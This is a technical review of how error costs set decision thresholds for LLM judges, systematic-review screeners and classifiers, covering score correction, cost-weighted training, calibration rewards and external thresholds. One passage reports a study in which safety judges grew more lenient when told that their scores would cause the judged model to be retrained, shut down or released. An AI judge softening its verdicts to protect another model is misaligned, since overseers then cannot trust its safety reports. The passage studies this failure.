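In fact-checking, how bad each error is depends on what happens after the verdict. Suppose a newspaper's checker sends every rejected claim to an editor, and the newspaper considers printing a false claim 20 times as bad as rechecking a true one. The checker should pass a claim only if the probability that it is true is at least 20/21, or about 95%. If a social network instead deleted every rejected claim, a wrong rejection would suppress a true statement, so the threshold should be lower.

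When a developer uses a judge to monitor a working product, missed faults make the product look better than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer transactions that detected only about one in five of the known failure patterns. If such a judge finds no faults, the developer learns very little about the true fault rate.

### Correcting a measured pass rate

When a judge scores a benchmark, wrong acceptances raise the score and wrong rejections lower it, so the two kinds of error partly cancel out. If the developer knows both error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests can correct the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models.

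Let θ be the true share of right answers, TPR the true-positive rate and TNR the true-negative rate. The judge accepts a share TPR of the right answers and a share 1 − TNR of the wrong ones, so the observed pass rate is

observed rate = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's answers, and tests against human labels show that it accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. The corrected estimate of the share of answers that are right is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. The table shows how 1,000 answers would produce these figures.

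| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 731 | 38 | 769 |
| Wrong answers | 69 | 162 | 231 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

With this judge, the two kinds of error cancel when 86% of a model's answers are right. The judge scores models below that rate too high and models above it too low. A weak model with a true rate of 30% would score 49.5%, so it would appear about 30 points behind the first model when the real gap is 47. This judge shrinks every difference between models to 65% of its true size.

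The correction also makes the result less certain. If the developer judges 1,000 answers and estimates the judge's error rates from 100 right and 100 wrong answers, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.70 to 0.85. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 0.775 to 0.825, which is misleadingly narrow. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the uncertainty grows quickly as the denominator approaches zero. For a judge with rates of 96% and 25%, the denominator is 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of almost five points in the corrected one.

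Having people grade a sample of the answers may give a more precise estimate than correcting a judge's score. In the example, human grades of 200 randomly chosen answers would estimate the true rate to within about six points, slightly better than the corrected score. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, and human grades alone were more precise in every case. The correction is most useful when a developer can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for many models.

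Error rates measured on a labeled sample can safely be used to correct a judge's results on other data only if the rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption in a study of peer reviews. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments made a similar point. On 164 pairs with known labels, its true-positive rate was 87.1% and its true-negative rate was 96.8%. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs.

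On competition mathematics, GPT-4o accepted about 80% of the stronger model's answers. Correcting that figure with the error rates measured on the weaker model's answers gives (0.80 + 0.583 − 1)/(0.608 + 0.583 − 1), or about 2.0, an impossible 200% of answers right. Lee and colleagues show that their correction remains valid when the share of right answers changes, but it can't account for a judge that treats one model's mistakes differently from another's.

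Jain and colleagues make a similar assumption in a method that estimates the error rates of all 14 judges together. With human labels for five models, the method estimated the sixth model's share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points in the worst case. But the labelled models all produced between 86% and 95% valid feedback, so the test did not include a very different model.

Even a perfect correction fixes only the average score. In the table above, the developer learns that about 69 of the 800 accepted answers are wrong, but not which ones, so each accepted answer still has a 91% chance of being right. To correct individual verdicts, the developer needs more information about each answer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asks the judge to rate each item several times and uses the number of positive ratings to estimate the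 probability that the item is right. Numerical scores also give more information than a yes or no. According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), calibrating such scores takes fewer human labels than the Rogan–Gladen formula, but the formula is more robust when developers can't control which cases people label.

### Screening studies for systematic reviews

A database search for a systematic review can return thousands of records, of which perhaps a few dozen are relevant. Screeners read the titles and abstracts and keep the promising papers for a full reading. Here, including a record counts as flagging it, and the true-positive rate is usually called recall. Wrongly including a paper adds some reading, but a wrongly excluded paper is usually lost to the review for good, and its absence may change the review's conclusion.

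If missing a relevant study is 500 times as bad as reading an irrelevant one, the screener should include any record with at least a 1-in-501 chance of being relevant. Reviewers rarely state such a ratio and instead set a target for recall. *SESR-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for reviews in software engineering, suggests a recall of at least 95% with a precision of around 50%, so about half of the included records would be relevant.

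*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on five medical reviews with 485 to 3,966 records each. The researchers refined the prompts with a "recall-first" strategy. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tried 515 prompts with Llama and Mistral models on four reviews. The table's false-positive rates for the first study are upper limits derived from the share of records left to read.

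| Model and prompts | Recall | False-positive rate | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, recall-first | 90% to 100% | At most 38% | 62% to 97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, recall-first | 90% to 100% | At most 35% | 65% to 97% |
| Qwen 2.5, recall-first | 77% to 89% | At most 24% | 76% to 99% |
| Llama and Mistral, average of all prompts | 83.6% | 63.4% | Not calculated |
| Llama and Mistral, prompts with the best F1 | 72.2% | 33.9% | 34.5% to 37.5% |

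Qwen saved the most reading in the first study but missed between a ninth and nearly a quarter of the relevant papers, which most reviewers would consider a poor trade-off. The prompts with the best F1 are an even worse choice, because they missed 28% of the relevant studies. This is not surprising, since maximising F1 implicitly sets how much worse one kind of error is than the other, as it did for the content moderators. The prompts' F1 of about 0.41 corresponds to a threshold of about 0.2, which treats a missed study as only four times as bad as an unnecessary reading.

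Relevant records are so rare that even a good screener includes many irrelevant ones. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six models on 23 reviews from the Cochrane Library, a collection of medical reviews. On a balanced set of 800 records, precision reached 92.7%. On all 119,695 records from the original searches, the best pairs of model and prompt had recall of 75.6% to 100% but precision of 0.4% to 9.6%. The rarity of relevant records can explain most of this drop. A screener with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of 95% when half the records are relevant, but about 9% when one in 200 is.

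Low precision can be acceptable. At 9%, reviewers read about 11 papers for each relevant one, which is reasonable if missing a study is hundreds of times worse than reading an extra paper. At 0.4%, they would read 250, and the model might save them little work. The same study also combined several models, or a model and a person. Some combinations found every relevant paper in the full set, with precision of up to 14.5%.

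Human screeners also miss studies. On the balanced set, the best human recall was 77.5%, while the best model's was 100%. These misses affect how recall is measured, because researchers usually treat past human decisions as the correct answers. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* compared GPT-4o with the people who screened for a regularly updated review of treatments for anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure. GPT-4o found every study that the review finally included, and in simulation it saved 65% to 85% of the work. But it kept only 58% to 100% of the records that the human screeners had kept at the abstract stage. People had included many of those records to be safe and later rejected them, so the 58% does not mean that the review would have lost 42% of its evidence.

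To aim for a particular recall, reviewers need a score for each record and a cut-off they can move. Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025), in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, asked three small models for such scores. Reviewers who already know 40 relevant papers can set the cut-off just low enough to include 38 of them, which gives a recall of 95% on the known papers. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) points out that with labels alone, a hesitant "include" leads to the same action as a confident one.

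A recall measured on so few papers is uncertain. With 38 of 40 found, the true recall could plausibly be as low as 83%. One review in the recall-first study had only 20 eligible papers, and a screener that found all 20 could still have a true recall of 86%. A single review is therefore too small to confirm that a screener meets a 95% target. A later section describes methods that allow for this uncertainty when setting the threshold.

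### Verbal hints and stated consequences

Reviewers often tell human screeners to include a paper when they are unsure. The same instruction might lower a model's threshold for inclusion, but a recall-first strategy can change many parts of a prompt, so its results can't be used to isolate the effect of this instruction. A direct test would add only this instruction to a neutral prompt, then check whether recall and the false-positive rate both rose along the same ROC curve. Recall can also rise for unhelpful reasons. In the study of 515 prompts, it was higher when the prompts contained less information about the review, probably because a model that isn't given the selection criteria has fewer grounds for excluding a paper.

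Judges respond to hints about strictness. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four judges a strict rubric for unsafe behaviour, then a more lenient one. Between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts changed, and at least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe, which is the right direction. But a small change in threshold should mainly affect doubtful cases, and the judges also changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts on cases classed as clear. The lenient rubric may have changed the judges' criteria for unsafe behaviour, much as a broader or narrower definition does in content moderation.

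Such hints can also make a judge less accurate. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models, a "lenient" persona lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 10.2 percentage points because the model began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell by 11.9 points with a "strict" persona because it began to reject correct solutions. The best judges hardly changed with either persona, so they stayed accurate, but a user can't easily adjust them this way.

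Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that unrelated context can move the threshold more than an instruction does. They added a completed example to the conversation, in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. Across three models and five wordings, this reduced wrong rejections by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with other context of the same length. The threshold moved every time. They detected no change in discrimination, but their test for that was only half as sensitive. For one Qwen model, the example reduced wrong rejections by 3.6 points, while an explicit instruction to be lenient reduced them by 1.8, which could be due to chance.

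These studies of judges and screeners show the models' operating points and how the models respond to verbal hints, but not whether they reason about costs. Testing that would require several stated cost ratios, as in the triage test.

The closest approach is *Context Over Content*, in which Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told three safety judges what their scores would lead to. In one version of the prompt, low scores would cause the judged model to be retrained. In another, they would cause it to be permanently shut down, and in a third, high scores would cause it to be released to millions of users. The researchers call the resulting leniency a bias, but some leniency is reasonable in the first two versions, which make wrongly calling a response unsafe a worse mistake. The third makes wrongly calling a response safe a worse mistake, so the judges should have become stricter.

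The judges became more lenient in all three. On one benchmark, the share of subtly harmful responses they called unsafe fell by 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points in all nine combinations of judge and prompt. The largest fall, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 under the promise of release. Across two benchmarks and all types of response, the judges became more lenient or did not change in 58 of 72 comparisons. This total exaggerates the pattern because it counts ties as leniency, even for responses such as plain refusals, which a judge had almost no reason to call unsafe under any prompt. The results on subtly harmful responses are more convincing. They resemble the failures in the diabetes study, where some models' answers moved in the same direction whichever error became more serious.

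## Training models to apply stated costs

Changing a prompt often moves a model's threshold by the wrong amount, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Training might give developers more control. The traditional method weights the costlier error more heavily during training. In a newer method, developers state the costs in each training example and teach the model which decision follows from them.

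### Weighting errors during training

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the right answers. Suppose a hospital considers a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The developer of an X-ray classifier can multiply the loss on every pneumonia case by 99, which teaches the classifier to predict pneumonia even when the evidence is weak. Alternatively, the developer can train with the ordinary loss and adjust the predictions afterwards. If ordinary training gives a patient a probability q of pneumonia, the adjusted prediction is

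99q / (99q + 1 − q),

so a probability of 10% becomes 92%.

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared these two methods on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a standard set of small photographs, using image models rather than language models. In each test, the researchers gave one class 99 times the weight of any other and ran each method five times. They judged both methods by the weighted loss, although only one had trained on it. The table also reports a score for the final decisions, which gives more credit for getting the emphasised class right.

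| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, ordinary training then adjustment | Decision score, weighted training | Decision score, ordinary training then adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
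| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ordinary training followed by adjustment gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training in every test. Its worst run beat the best run of weighted training for every class except infiltration. The decisions differed much less, because a better probability changes a decision only if it falls on the other side of the threshold. Elkan had expected weighting to make little difference, but these results suggest that it can do some harm.

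Autor and colleagues explain the harm by distinguishing what a classifier learns about a case from what it chooses to predict. Weighting leads to the right choice but can reduce the reward for learning. With a 99:1 weighting, the best prediction is 92% for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for a patient with a 50% chance. Both predictions are high, so the classifier gains little by telling the two patients apart. Suppose there are equal numbers of both kinds of patient, and the classifier starts by giving everyone a 30% chance. Learning to tell them apart would reduce the ordinary loss by 17% but the weighted loss by only 11%.

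The same calculation gives the opposite result for rare conditions. If the two groups have chances of 0.1% and 1%, separating them reduces the ordinary loss by 6% and the weighted loss by 15%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and only 0.3% of their training X-rays showed pneumonia, so weakened incentives may not be the whole explanation. Weighting also makes a few X-rays dominate training, which could make the estimates less precise. The researchers reject a similar statistical explanation because ordinary training did worse than weighted training when they left its predictions unadjusted. That reason isn't convincing, because even a very precise probability needs adjusting before it reflects a 99:1 ratio.

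Weighting builds one cost ratio into the model, which is a drawback when the model serves many customers. A children's story service and a legal research tool, for example, would each need their own version.

### Teaching the decision rule

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues put the costs in the prompt, so the costs can vary from case to case. They trained three Gemma 4 models from Google, with about 5, 8 and 12 billion weights, and three Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba, with 2, 4 and 9 billion. Organisations often need models this small because their data must stay on their own computers or because each answer must be cheap.

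The researchers took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures, and wrote each case as a short text. They combined every case with five cost ratios (1:10, 1:5, 1:1, 5:1 and 10:1) and eight descriptions of the decision. They gave each prompt twice, for a total of 16,000 decision prompts.

A college is deciding whether to support a student who has passed none of nine courses. Suppose the model's reference belief, the average of five estimates made without costs in the prompt, is an 85% chance that the student will drop out. At the original costs of 100 for needless support and 1,000 for failing to step in, the threshold for intervening is a 0.091 probability of dropping out. Supporting the student has an expected cost of 0.15 × 100 = 15, and holding back has an expected cost of 0.85 × 1,000 = 850, so the model learns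 to answer "0.85, intervene". If failing to step in costs only 10, the threshold rises to 0.909. Support still has an expected cost of 15, but the expected cost of holding back falls to 8.5, so the model learns to answer "0.85, hold".

This differs from weighting the loss because the probability in the training answer stays at 0.85 whatever the costs, which affect only the action. Training weights all errors equally, so it doesn't push the model to neglect distinctions between cases. But it also doesn't teach the model to predict better, because the training answers never include whether the student really dropped out. If only 40% of such students drop out, the trained model will apply the threshold correctly to a probability that is far too high.

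Yamin and colleagues trained two versions of each model. The direct version gives only the probability and the action. The chain-of-thought version writes out its reasoning about the case, then calculates the expected value of each option. To write the training answers for this version, the researchers took the model's own reasoning from one of its five estimates and added the correct calculation.

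They measured belief distortion separately from decision error, which is the share of actions that do not follow from the probability in the same reply. Suppose the threshold for intervening is 0.909 and the model answers "0.95, intervene" for the student. Its belief has shifted by 0.10 from 0.85, but its decision is correct because 0.95 is above the threshold. If it answers "0.85, intervene", its belief has not shifted, but its decision is wrong because 0.85 is below the threshold.

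If σ_C is the standard deviation of the probabilities given with a decision and σ_A that of the ones given without costs, chance alone should produce an average gap between the two of

√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5).

The 5 is there because the reference belief averages five answers. If both standard deviations are 0.10, this gap is about 0.087. A measured gap of 0.20 would then mean an excess of √(0.20² − 0.087²), or 0.18.

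### New subjects and new descriptions

Before training, when the six models had to answer directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. The larger models were hardly better. Mentioning payoffs also shifted the models' probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 more than chance would. The measure ignores direction, so it can't show whether the models raised their probabilities when misses were costly, which would count the cost twice.

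Some of the decision errors may come from the wording. One description presents the same loss twice, first as what intervening averts and then as the result of doing nothing. A model that counted the loss both as a gain from acting and as a cost of not acting would halve its threshold, for example from 0.909 to 0.455. The insurance description could be misread in a similar way. But these are only two of the eight descriptions, so misreading them can't explain error rates this high across the whole test.

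Asking for written reasoning was enough to fix most of the decision errors in three of the models. When told to compare expected values, the largest Gemma and the two larger Qwen models made errors in only 5% to 8% of decisions. The three smaller models still made errors in 15% to 50% of decisions, even with an added worked example.

To test whether training had taught a general rule, the researchers kept five of the 20 subjects out of training. They also trained each version eight times, leaving out two of the eight descriptions each time. In half of these runs, the two missing descriptions were similar to each other, such as a bet and a financial contract, so training included nothing like either one. In the other half, training still included a description similar to each missing one.

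The decision rule transferred well to new subjects. For five of the six direct models, the error rate on new subjects was within three percentage points of the rate on familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower. The rule transferred less well to new descriptions. When training had included nothing similar, the direct models made errors in 16% to 43% of decisions, though each still did better than before training.

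Chain-of-thought training gave the best decisions overall. On familiar descriptions, the largest Gemma and the two larger Qwen models made errors in fewer than 2% of decisions. But on descriptions unlike any in training, the middle Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models did worse than they had with a chain-of-thought prompt and no training. They may have learned to reproduce familiar calculations at the expense of working out unfamiliar ones.

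Belief distortion followed the opposite pattern. Direct training reduced the excess shift to between 0.02 and 0.12. New descriptions raised it by at most 0.02, while new subjects doubled or tripled it. Chain-of-thought training also stabilised the beliefs of the four smallest models. It brought little or no improvement in the largest Gemma and Qwen models, whose beliefs were already about as stable with a chain-of-thought prompt alone.

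The tests used new subjects and descriptions, but all five cost ratios had appeared in training. Six of the eight descriptions also always paired an amount of 100 with one of five other amounts. A direct model could therefore have learned which amount goes with which cut-off without learning to calculate a threshold. Testing the trained models at 3:1 or 50:1, with different amounts of money, would show whether they had learned the calculation.

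Several frontier models already followed stated cost ratios closely in emergency triage when they could reason first, so the training is most useful for small models that must answer briefly.

### Recognising a missing cost

Decision-makers don't always know both costs. To test whether models can identify missing costs, Yamin and colleagues removed the false-positive cost, the false-negative cost or both from half of the prompts. In the student's case, they replaced the cost of needless support with a statement that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. For these prompts, the model had to report a probability and identify what was missing, without making a decision.

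Without training, the models identified the situation correctly in 11% to 43% of direct answers. Always answering that nothing was missing would have scored 50%. Training helped a great deal, but the models that were best at detecting missing costs were not the best at making decisions when both costs were stated. The researchers combined two trained models. A direct model checks whether a cost is missing and, if none is, passes the case to a chain-of-thought model trained only on cases that state both costs.

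| System | Situation identified correctly | Wrong decisions on complete cases | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct model | 85% to 99.7% | 12% to 27% | 78% to 94% |
| One chain-of-thought model | 59% to 93% | 9% to 50% | Lower than the direct model in every case |
| Two models combined | 85% to 99.7% | 2% to 18% | 88% to 99% for five of the six models |

For the smallest Gemma model, the combined system was slightly worse than the direct model alone.

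The test of missing information was easier than it looks, because a simple text search could find every missing cost. In all eight descriptions, the sentence with the false-positive cost begins "If the event does not occur" and the one with the false-negative cost begins "If the event occurs". None of the replacement sentences contains either phrase. The high scores therefore don't show that the models would notice missing information in a customer's own instructions.

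Refusing to decide is also sometimes unnecessary. If the student has an 85% chance of dropping out and a missed dropout costs 1,000, support is better unless needless support costs more than about 5,700. A college that knew that its tutoring cost far less than that could choose support without knowing the exact cost.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Yamin and colleagues' method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but reinforcement learning can improve them. The usual reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, encourages guessing, as does the grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model also state its confidence q, and they subtract the squared error in q from the reward. The reward is then 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, that is 0.99 for a right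 answer and −0.81 for a wrong one.

If the true chance of being right is c and the model reports a confidence of q, the expected reward is 2cq − q². This reaches its maximum, c², when q equals c. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right. A logarithmic penalty, another common way to reward honest probabilities, would not work here, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0.

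Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. With the usual reward, 63.0% of its answers were right and its calibration error was 0.37. The new reward cut the calibration error to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy (62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 with the usual one. However, confidence that is off by 21 percentage points on average can still fall on the wrong side of many thresholds.

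*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* argues that the reward for correctness should have more weight than the penalty for poor calibration. <br>

When a reward weights correctness and calibration equally, as Damani and colleagues' does, raising the chance of a right answer from zero to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward. The reward therefore provides little incentive for improvement on the model's hardest questions.

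This kind of reward can be derived from error costs. Suppose a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t and abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer when its chance of being right is above t. If software releases an answer only when the model's stated confidence q is at least t, the average score over all values of t from 0 to 1 is q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use, so their reward trains the model to state confidence that software can use with any threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a similar reward by averaging over thresholds, and also tries weighting very low and very high thresholds more heavily.

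The training doesn't give the model any costs or teach it to compare its confidence with a threshold. Software can make that comparison instead, as the next section explains. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a threshold in the training. It finds the confidence threshold that keeps the error rate within a user's tolerance, then rewards right answers with confidence above the threshold and wrong answers with confidence below it.

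### Rewarding obedience to a stated threshold

Developers can also put the threshold, t, in the prompt and reward the model for following it. An early attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The trained model behaved almost identically at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to a routine step in the training method.

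The method has the model answer each question several times, then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and half are abstentions, which score 0. A wrong answer scores −1 at a threshold of 0.5 and −9 at a threshold of 0.9. Subtracting the average changes these scores to −0.5 and −4.5, but dividing by the standard deviation makes both −1, which removes the difference between the penalties. The same happens in any group with only two different rewards, and groups with all three (for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions) were rare.

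He and colleagues removed the division. Penalties at high thresholds then became so large that they could destabilise training, so the researchers multiplied all the rewards by a factor that gradually fell to 1 − t. At a threshold of 0.9, this changed the rewards for right and wrong answers from 1 and −9 to 0.1 and −0.9. Neither the ratio between them nor the correct decision changed.

As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the resulting Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. That is still below the requested 90%. The model did worst on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, where it would have scored higher by always abstaining.

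These rewards make errors count for more, which raises the concern that Autor and colleagues describe, but these results show little sign of harm. When the models had to answer every question, the smaller one got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A larger model with 30 billion weights got 64.1% right, compared with 64.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

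He and colleagues also compared their models with ones trained on Damani and colleagues' reward. For the latter, software applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence. The external threshold gave a higher overall score with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214) and a lower one with the larger model (0.236 against 0.261). Training the model to make the decision itself therefore has no clear advantage in accuracy, although it removes the need for the software.

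Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had less success with a Qwen3 model of 14 billion weights. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions the model answered by about two percentage points, and by just as much when the reward did not depend on the stated threshold. They had also left out the division by the standard deviation, so removing it is not enough on its own to make a model distinguish thresholds. But they used rewards of 1 − t and −t throughout, and He and colleagues' model also failed to distinguish thresholds with those rewards. Terven and colleagues also trained on far fewer questions, 504 instead of 30,000.

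They got better results by leaving the model unchanged and training a separate selector to judge its answers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's calibrated confidence released answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On a second set of questions, the selector still scored slightly worse than always abstaining.

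Another risk of training a model to abstain is that it may abstain on every attempt at a question, which makes all its rewards zero and leaves it nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse and favours training the model's stated confidence instead.

### Moving the criterion directly

A developer can also make a model more or less ready to say yes without teaching it anything about costs. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* does this with questions about whether to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scores each use from −3 to 3 by how much closer it brings the room to normal. "Yes" is the correct answer when the score is above zero. The researchers measure a model's criterion by the score at which it says yes half the time. A positive criterion means the model is too reluctant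 to use the tool.

The researchers first used activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's activations while it answers. On a separate test of 600 requests, half of which called for a tool, steering raised the share of requests on which a Mistral model used a tool from 37% to 55%. Its accuracy fell by about three percentage points because it also used tools more often when it shouldn't have. They considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value.

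Steering has to be applied every time the model answers. Self-distillation is meant to make the change permanent by training a model to reproduce the token probabilities of its own steered copy. The table shows how four models trained this way performed on new tool questions.

| Model | Criterion before | Criterion after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.33 | −2.11 | 60% | 64% |
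| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.88 | 0.86 | 65% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.17 | 0.30 | 59% | 61% |
| Mistral 24B | Above 3 | 0.19 | 59% | 62% |

Discrimination did not change significantly in any of the four models, although the estimates for Qwen3-8B and Mistral were too uncertain to rule out a moderate change. The models also became more willing to act when tested on six other benchmarks. Accuracy generally rose where a model had been too reluctant to act, and fell by up to about ten percentage points where it had already been too willing.

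Part of the change was a preference for the word "yes". When the researchers asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, most of the shift on the tool questions reversed. But on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, the two models they checked shifted more than a preference for "yes" could explain.

None of these experiments included a stated error cost. The distilled models have a new fixed criterion, and there is no evidence that a prompt would change it. The researchers chose the steering strength that moved the criterion furthest without much change in discrimination, which is why Qwen3-8B went from too reluctant to almost equally overeager. To apply a 10:1 cost ratio, a developer would need labelled cases to find the right strength.

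Fifty labelled examples from each benchmark were usually enough to choose a direction and strength that did not reduce accuracy. But when the model answered with a single token, adding a constant to that token's score worked as well in 19 of 20 comparisons. This is the same as moving a threshold on the model's token probabilities, and it requires no training or change to the activations.

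## Calibration and thresholds set outside the model

Ordinary software can apply the error costs after the model has scored each case. The model estimates the probability that a case is positive, and a line of code compares the estimate with c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN). The prompt never mentions costs, so they can't distort the estimate. The children's story service and the legal research tool could share one set of scores, and either could change its cost ratio without running the model again. Autor and colleagues' image classifiers did better with this method than with weighted training, and in the RiskEval abstention tests the method scored higher on the hardest questions than the models' own decisions. But it works only if the scores are well calibrated or the operator has labelled cases to correct them with.

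Suppose a model gives each of 100 posts a 0.05 probability of being a threat, but 15 of them are threats. If a missed threat costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.091, so the software passes all 100 posts, at a cost of 15 × 10 = 150. Flagging them all would have cost 85, or 1 for each harmless post. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5, and passing the posts is right even though the model underestimates the risk, because it costs 15 instead of 85.

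A wrong probability changes the decision only if the threshold lies between that probability and the true rate. For these posts, it does so at every cost ratio from about 5.7:1 to 19:1. If the model had given 0.45 to posts with a true rate of 0.55, the error would change the decision only at ratios between about 0.8:1 and 1.2:1. An error of ten percentage points therefore does the most harm near 0 or 1, which is where extreme cost ratios put the threshold.

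### Written and token probabilities

Some of the early evidence on calibration comes from *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), in which 17 models predicted from ten facts in US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Nobody could be certain of the answer from those facts, so a calibrated model would have to give many intermediate probabilities. The researchers read the models' token probabilities for the answers to a multiple-choice question, and in a separate prompt asked the models to write a probability.

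The token probabilities ranked people well, with AUROCs of at least 0.80 in 14 models, but their calibration errors ranged from 0.14 to 0.63. Instruction-trained models gave probabilities too close to 0 or 1, while those from base models were usually too close to 0.5. In eight of the nine instruction-trained models, written probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities. For GPT-4o mini, using written probabilities reduced the calibration error from 0.24 to 0.05 and the AUROC only from 0.85 to 0.83.

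Those models are now old, and later research hasn't settled which kind of probability is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one ranks higher can depend on how they are compared, even for the same answers. Token probabilities also depend on which letter stands for which answer. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) found this effect large enough to justify assigning the letters at random.

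Token probabilities are a particularly poor measure of confidence when a model reasons before it answers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) measured how well Qwen3-32B's confidence separated its right labels from its wrong ones on four datasets. With reasoning switched on, the average AUROC of the token probabilities fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance, while the average for the model's written probabilities stayed at 0.66. This is probably because the reasoning already determines the label before the model writes it, so the label's token gets a high probability whether or not the label is right.

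System One models, a newer type of classifier, give probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. TypeSafe AI introduced the type with Jev. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found that Jev's average probability for its top answer exceeded its accuracy on 20 of 22 datasets. By contrast, *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) found that a hosted model of this type was systematically underconfident, and that when one kind of error counted more than the other, using the model's probabilities could give worse results than taking its top answer.

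Calibration also varies with the task. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Jev's calibration error was 0.03 on one set of moderation prompts and 0.29 on a set of scientific documents it judged for relevance. So an operator can't rely on a calibration result from someone else's task.

### Scores in round numbers

The probabilities that language models write in their answers tend to be round numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that most are multiples of five between 80% and 100%. When Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B classify 872 film reviews as positive or negative, it used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers gave exactly 95%.

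An operator can place a threshold only between two of these confidence values. When the operator set aside the 23.6% of reviews with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the rest was 97.9%. To reach 98%, the operator had to move the threshold to the next value and set aside 39.7% of the reviews.

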